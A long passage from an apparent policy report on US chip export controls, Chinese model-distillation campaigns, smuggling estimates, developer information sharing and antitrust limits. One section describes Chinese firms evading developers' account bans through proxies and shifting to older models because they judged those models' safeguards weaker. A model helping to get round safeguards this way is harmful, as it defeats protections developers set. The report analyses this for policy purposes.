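Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, and that it traced some accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying records. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to emphasise the problem, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted the government's help against its competitors. A memo from Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic tied its accusations to the case for chip controls.

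The best outside support comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name six companies, five of which Anthropic also accused, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They may have relied partly on information from the developers, so their findings aren't necessarily independent.

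Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. DeepSeek later updated them, which may explain the entry. The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot would have had a few weeks at most to do so before Kimi K3 came out in July.

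China rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). On the available evidence, large-scale distillation very likely happened, but it is unclear how much it helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic said it could not measure them precisely. The published evidence does not fully support the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy.

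### Sharing warnings

Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models, so a company that spreads its requests across three American developers may not look suspicious to any of them. To catch such cases, developers can compare records through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. For example, OpenAI could use a warning from Anthropic about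 a proxy network to look for the same network, but not to win over Anthropic's customers.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. The Forum says the wider agreement has led to concrete security improvements, but it has published no figures on warnings sent or accounts closed. The US agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled, but its developer, xAI, is not one of the Forum's six members. The Forum said in its *Progress Update* that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

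### Could developers run a pilot themselves?

A small group of developers could test a common access rule much sooner than a group of governments could. They already hold the account records, and they can change a rule within days if it blocks the wrong people. They can also observe evasion more closely than a customs agency usually can. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

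Evaders can also act fast. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Zhipu's case is more worrying for a voluntary group, because one company's safeguards mostly shifted the problem to other models, including its own older one. Zhipu's researchers tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. They then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

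A pilot among developers would need the same minimum checks for all its members and all their comparable models. Even then, customers could go to a developer outside the group. Members also compete for customers, so each would have a reason to apply the checks loosely or to leave once the checks became expensive, and the others could not stop it from leaving.

Developers also can't investigate much beyond their own systems. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. A government could demand the shell company's bank records, at least if the company operated within the jurisdiction of that government's courts. Anthropic can only close the accounts it finds and pass on what it knows.

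A pilot run by developers could show how many accounts a check catches, how many honest customers it blocks and how quickly evaders adapt. An outsider would need to review the records, because otherwise the companies would be evaluating themselves.

### When rivals refuse the same customer

Competition law limits what developers can agree on with each other. Anthropic, acting alone, can usually refuse to sell to Alibaba. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree not to sell to Alibaba, they risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

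Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US courts apply section 1 in two ways. They treat "naked" restraints, such as price-fixing or a bare agreement to limit output, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against the harm. Joint refusals to deal can fall into either group. The legal risk is greatest when powerful companies cut off a competitor from something it needs, and Alibaba is a competitor of the American developers as well as a would-be customer.

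A safety motive may not justify suppressing competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected this defense. Developers could more persuasively argue that they were protecting their products from fraud, because preventing fraud arguably supports competition. That argument would justify refusing to serve proven offenders more easily than banning every Chinese-owned company.

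Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU. It can apply to American companies if, for example, they jointly refuse to supply the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Agreements that improve products or promote technical progress are exempt if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and competition is not eliminated. Safety alone does not exempt an agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a violation.

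The risk depends largely on what the companies share and who makes the final decision:

- **Lower risk:** sharing technical signs of fraud, weaknesses in safeguards and defensive methods, with each company deciding what to do about a customer.
- **Moderate risk:** writing a common standard for customer checks. It is safer if any developer can use it and if it doesn't dictate prices or whom to serve.
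- **Higher risk:** agreeing on a list of customers that everyone must refuse, on release dates or on limits to training.

According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, US competition agencies said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information for ordinary cybersecurity was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter doesn't stop a private company from suing.

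Beyond that, the rules are less clear. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. AI companies have since sought a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Guidance would probably be enough for a pilot that only shares warnings.

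### From a company's list to a government's

There is no clear case of a government turning a developer's access rule into a general regulation. The closest example is Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already limited to a few organisations before the Commerce Department approved its own list.

The two lists differed mainly in who could change them. Anthropic could add a partner to its original programme by itself, but under the order it needed the government's permission. A government order also avoids the antitrust problem that a joint refusal would create, because Anthropic did not need to reach an agreement with its rivals.

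OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 falls somewhere between a voluntary restriction and an ordered one, because it followed a government request. The launch came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, and OpenAI may have taken the request more seriously because of that order, so it is hard to tell how well a purely voluntary rule would have worked.

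## Have the chip controls worked?

Supporters want the chip controls to keep particular chips out of China, limit the total computing power Chinese developers can use, and slow Chinese AI progress. A control can achieve one of these aims without the others. If a Chinese company can't import Nvidia's B200 but rents the same chip in Malaysia, the control has kept the chip out of China without reducing the company's computing power. If the company loses computing power but learns to train models with less, its models may barely fall behind.

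Evidence about the controls' effects is strongest for chips, because analysts can roughly count them, and weakest for AI capability, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

### Which chips reached China

Until 2025 the controls did more to change which chips China imported lawfully than to stop the imports. After the first rules in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China. These chips calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. When BIS restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates at about 15 per cent of the speed of its contemporary, the H200.

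*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts China's lawful chip imports since 2020 at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. About 400,000 of the total, or 86 per cent, came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to comply with American limits.

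H100-equivalents understate what some of these chips can do. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 moves data in and out of its memory very quickly, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model for users). According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for this.

The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. The think tank Brookings describes Chinese authorities as unwilling to let their companies buy American chips. Legal imports have therefore been low since mid-2025 partly because Beijing chose to limit them.

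The controls covered more powerful chips from the start, but smugglers brought many of them into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

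Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated it in two ways:

- **From the export side**, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
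- **From the Chinese side**, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers by how much each probably sold, and added something for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was about 700,000.

The export-side estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The true total is 250,000 if investigators and journalists find 80 per cent of all smuggling, and 2 million if they find 10 per cent. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

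ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 is fairly close to Epoch's, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates build on the CNAS model. Almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of known cases come from two cases, one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and the other involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Neither case had been proven in court when Epoch published its estimate.

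Trade statistics are separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could also come from differences in record-keeping, since a country may record goods under their origin or under the last port they passed through.

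C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much less but documented it better. It traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often inside larger contracts with little-known suppliers. These cases show that restricted chips get through, but there are far too few of them to estimate how many.

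### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the Singaporean arm of a Chinese video game company and took its current name in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

The missing 50,000 chips are the main reason to suspect large-scale smuggling, but they don't prove it. Some could have been in storage, in transit, or at sites that Nvidia's count missed. Epoch's model therefore allows for the possibility that none went to China.

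A BIS official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. American officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China. Nvidia said it had found no sign of smuggling.

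Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. The police questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and kept her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded they did not have enough evidence that she had committed a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). She left the company in August 2025.

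The affair became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy, and China rejected the allegation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

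Megaspeed is known to have bought an enormous number of chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules mostly allowed at the time. The allegation that it also sent chips to China remains unproven more than two years after American officials' first visit.

### Smuggling cases in court

A smaller case provides firmer evidence. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, falsifying paperwork about the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Epoch interprets the plea deal to mean that 1,776 of the chips are believed to have reached China.

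As in the Toshiba case, false paperwork hid what the goods were, but the payments left a trail. Encrypted texts have also exposed smuggling methods (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

The Supermicro case is much larger, but it still rested on allegations when Epoch described it. Prosecutors accused several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest did too.

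BIS had stopped shipments to the front company well before the indictment became public. Investigations like this rarely recover the chips, but they can reveal years of earlier sales, because a smuggler who is caught usually has old customers and invoices.

### Who is looking for the chips?

BIS has few people and little money for the amount of trade it polices. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 to cover export controls of every kind. Megaspeed's reported imports alone were worth about 24 times that amount. For years BIS had only one officer stationed abroad to check buyers across Southeast Asia and Australia, where much of the suspected diversion takes place.

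Staff can't fix every problem. For example, existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on smuggling, as CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) explains. Chip makers know their direct customers but often don't know who has the chips a year later. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

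American officials also depend on governments with different laws. Singapore expects its companies to respect other countries' rules but does not enforce unilateral foreign export controls, so its police investigated Megaspeed for false declarations. In China, selling a chip that the United States restricts is not a crime.

Some of the delay comes from disagreement in Washington that a larger budget would not have settled. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the American broadcaster CNBC that several agencies had pressed for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The Commerce Department, which makes that decision, had not listed the company, according to Standart's *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития*, a Bulgarian report of Bessent's remarks.

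### How much computing power do Chinese developers have?

ChinaTalk's estimate covers every main source of computing power, up to roughly the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
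| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A companion article started from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared their estimates only after finishing them. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

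The table still gives an incomplete picture because it includes chips that have since failed and measures theoretical speed. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support, which makes them harder to run in large clusters, and Chinese chips often perform worse in practice because their software is less mature.

Rented capacity is the largest entry and the least certain. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects it to provide a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh). American cloud companies' data centres may add more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by over 60 per cent. That figure describes only what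 is possible, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can more easily gather intelligence on data centres in the United States.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to China matters little. Customers can also carry the training data by hand. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and planned to bring the finished models home. Carnegie finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

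The potential effect of the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on how much of their computing power Chinese developers rent abroad. If they rent 25 per cent and the rule removes half of that, their total computing power would fall by 12.5 per cent. With ChinaTalk's figure of 36 per cent, it would fall by 18 per cent. If developers replaced half of the lost capacity with smuggled or Chinese chips, the 12.5 per cent loss would shrink to 6.25 per cent.

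A one-time loss of that size would not last long. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China's total computing power grew at the same rate, it would make up a loss of an eighth in less than two months. The rule would matter more if it kept slowing growth, or if the lost capacity included the big clusters that companies use for their best models.

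### China's share of the world's computing power

China has far less computing power than the United States on every available measure. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent is in the United States. This estimate counts chips by location, so it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

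*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 large systems, put China's share somewhat higher, at 15 per cent, and the United States' at about 75 per cent. The two studies counted different things, so the difference doesn't show that China has lost ground.

China's capacity is also less concentrated. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

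Chinese factories are still far from closing the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, using different units and a different comparison, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

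On this evidence, the controls have probably limited China's total computing power without stopping it from growing. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory may have had a larger effect than the better-known restrictions on finished chips, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators often express a capability gap as a delay. If a Chinese model is seven months behind, it performs about as well as the best American model did seven months earlier. In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this delay for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones since 2023, and open-weight models with closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The table's last row is from the July 2026 cyber tests of Kimi K3.

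| Evaluator | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with the best American models | About six to eight months behind |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese models with best American models since 2023 | Seven months behind on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | About three months behind on average |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models on a simulated network attack | Success in one of ten attempts, against six or seven |

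The three-month figure does not mean that China is only three months behind, because it also covers open-weight models from American companies such as Meta, whose Llama models were among the best for much of the period. An average over several years can also hide a recent change.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. A developer can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, and distillation from American models may help most with the common tasks those benchmarks contain. Long cyberattacks require a model to complete many steps without a serious mistake, so a modest difference in skill can produce a large difference in success rate. The cyber result can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing when an earlier American model would have succeeded once in ten attempts.

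All these figures compare only models that outsiders can test. American developers may have better models that they haven't released, which would make the real gap larger. A Chinese company that releases its models sooner after training than American developers do would also look closer to the frontier than it is.

The gap in capability is smaller than the gap in computing power might suggest. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of a rival's computing power would need almost two years to match the rival's current performance through better methods alone, but Chinese developers seem to need about seven months.

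Chip controls could greatly reduce China's computing power but have only a small effect on its best model, partly because countries don't use all their chips to train models. American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers and run experiments, while a Chinese company can concentrate what it has on one important model. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and distil American models. The controls might have a larger effect on how many people can use China's best model.

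### Did the controls cause the gap?

Chinese developers have said that a lack of chips holds them back. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly described similar shortages.

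Their behaviour fits these statements. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed training of its next model.

A chip shortage in China doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it, since American developers also complain that they can't get enough chips. China's leading AI companies might have bought fewer chips even without the controls, because they have less revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the top six earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the controls may be partly responsible for that lower revenue, because companies short of chips can serve fewer paying customers.

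Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies and officials focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and robots than on reaching the most capable model first. He attributed this partly to limited computing power and capital, and partly to government policy.

Separating these causes would require comparing China with a similar country that faced no controls, and no such country exists. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules and set off a surge in investment in the United States. American developers would probably have pulled ahead for a while even if BIS had done nothing.

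Companies in France and Germany could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, and none of them caught up with the leading American developers. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to close the gap. But Europe is an imperfect comparison for China, which has more AI researchers and larger technology companies, so this doesn't show that chips made no difference in China.

Researchers could also compare the models of ByteDance, which rents many Nvidia chips abroad, with those of a Chinese company that relies on Huawei. But ByteDance is also much richer than most of its competitors, and the companies with the best engineers may find it easiest to get good chips. The comparison could suggest how much access to Nvidia chips helps a company, but not how far ahead China would be without any controls.

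The controls probably contributed to the gap, since the developers' own statements make it hard to believe that they had no effect. The size of that contribution is still unknown, and no available study supports a precise claim such as "the controls delayed China by a year".

### Did the controls make China more efficient?

Critics argue that Chinese companies learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which improved how it used memory and training data, then released a strong model priced well below those of its American competitors. Chatham House argues that developers can now gain so much from better methods that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint.

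There is good evidence that Chinese companies adapted. SemiAnalysis mentions that a company can run models more cheaply by processing many users' requests in one large batch, or by splitting the work on each request between machines suited to each stage.

DeepSeek's best-known success, V3, is weak evidence against tight controls because a skilled team trained it on good chips that the first rules had failed to restrict. The company used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until BIS restricted them in October 2023.

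Efficiency also doesn't replace computing power. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can use it too and still train a much larger model. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can adopt them. Scarcity may have made Chinese companies look for savings sooner, but American companies also have strong reasons to cut costs, and nobody knows which improvements companies would have found without it.

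### Did they help Chinese chipmakers?

Export controls reduced foreign competition in Huawei's large home market. Some opponents of the controls therefore argue that selling more American chips would slow China's chip industry by taking its customers. The Institute for Progress disagrees because it thinks Chinese chipmakers already have more demand than they can meet, and that Beijing would protect them from American competition anyway. China's restrictions on H20 imports support the second point.

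China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls aren't the only reason for its efforts to build one. They have probably made those efforts more urgent but harder to carry out. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay.

Epoch's work on Huawei shows that much of the progress still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 510,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

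The limits on equipment matter as well. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. That forecast assumes China won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

DeepSeek's plans will be an early test. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a report that the company wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a new data centre, to run models rather than train them. By November, according to Singh, DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still train mostly with Nvidia's software. Huawei may struggle to supply DeepSeek quickly, since 160,000 chips would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei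 to make in 2026.

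## Why do members stay in a coalition or leave it?

When a coalition keeps a technology from a rival, every member shares the security benefit, but the firms that stop selling bear the cost. A government therefore does best if the others refuse to sell while its own firms keep selling, and worst if it refuses alone. Suppliers outside the coalition can also replace what the members withhold, which is called backfill.

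### A worked example

In this invented example, a country buys 100 chipmaking machines a year from three foreign firms, each based in a different state. Firm A supplies 60, firm B 25 and firm C 15. A's government then bans sales to the country. B and C replace 70 per cent of A's sales, or 42 machines, with B selling 30 more than before and C selling 12 more.

Buyer's new supply: 100 − 60 + 42 = 82 machines

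A loses all its sales to the buyer, but the buyer loses only 18 per cent of its supply, so A gives up about 3.3 sales for each machine the buyer goes without.

Now suppose B's government joins the ban, and C can't produce any more than it already does.

| | A sells | B sells | C sells | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 60 | 25 | 15 | None |
| A refuses | 0 | 55 | 27 | 18% |
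| A and B refuse | 0 | 0 | 27 | 73% |

With B in the coalition, the buyer's loss is four times as large. Together, A and B have given up 85 of their original sales, or about 1.2 for each machine denied to the buyer.

But A's ban also raised the number of sales B would lose by joining, from 25 to 55. A government that cared only about exports would stay out, but one that shared A's security concerns might join, because each sale B gave up would now deny the buyer a machine.

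The result can also change over time. If C builds a second factory and doubles its output to 54 machines, the buyer's loss falls to 46 per cent. The buyer, which a coalition can't recruit, may also learn to make its own machines. ASML has warned of this in opposing the MATCH Act, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese firms would have "a lot more motivation" without ASML's tools. But he also told investors that a major Chinese competitor was unlikely, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). If he is right, backfill from China itself is a long way off for lithography, although it may come sooner for simpler tools.

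The example probably overstates A's loss when machines are scarce, because A could sell them to someone else.

### Which firms lose most

China matters much more to some suppliers than to others. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 33 per cent. A lower figure of 29 per cent probably also counts income from servicing. The share was falling in 2026, but not steadily. ASML's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters, raising China's share of its system sales from 14 to 23 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Tokyo Electron has relied on China even more, for over 40 per cent of its sales during much of 2024.

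ASML also earns money by servicing machines it has already sold. Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that Chinese-owned factories had 343 immersion lithography machines by early 2026. IO+ reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, thinks a ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Under the softened version of the MATCH Act, the loss would depend on how many servicing licences Washington granted.

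American toolmakers have the opposite complaint, because their Dutch and Japanese rivals can still service advanced Chinese factories (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). KLA expected the 2022 rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by nearly $900 million (The Diplomat, 2023). Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, says it would create "a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers" (Asianet Newsable's *US Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Close China Semiconductor Loopholes*).

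South Korea's two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have factories as well as customers in China. Before the 2022 controls, SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi held roughly 40 per cent of the company's capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to China Focus' *The Alliance Tax*. A firm can look for new customers but can't move a chip factory, and a memory factory that can't import new tools soon becomes outdated. The United States gave both companies a one-year exemption in 2022 and a lasting authorisation in 2023, then revoked the authorisation in 2025. The factories could keep running only with permission that Washington could withdraw.

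Nvidia now depends much less on China. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024 and 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. Sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, but sales elsewhere grew faster.

That growth makes the cost of the controls hard to measure. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell. But the study covered controls on many kinds of goods, and most of its data came from before the AI boom.

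The evidence on research spending is weaker. Chipmakers fund research from revenue, so lost sales could shrink their research budgets, which would eventually weaken the coalition's lead. This is plausible for a toolmaker that loses a third of its market, but much less so for Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue over the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that other customers would buy the chips and the restriction would not reduce total revenue. The United States is therefore asking allies to accept losses that its most important AI company can largely avoid.

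### Selling chips to the country under control

Allies also have to judge whether the United States will keep its own restrictions. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume H20 chip sales to China, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang then agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the company's AI chip revenue in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

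Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration allowed H20 sales to China because a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and because the decision was part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. President Trump described the government's 15 per cent share of the revenue as payment to the United States for approving the sales. That share would have been worth only about $7.5 million in the quarter to October 2025, when H20 sales were about $50 million.

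The H200, a far faster chip that Trump agreed to allow in December 2025, was a much bigger concession. Under the licensing policy of January 2026, BIS considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and moves data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions, besides the customer checks that buyers must carry out:

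- Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use at home.
- The sales can't reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

The chips also have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the US government collects a 25 per cent import tariff on them. This arrangement probably serves a legal purpose as well as a financial one, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

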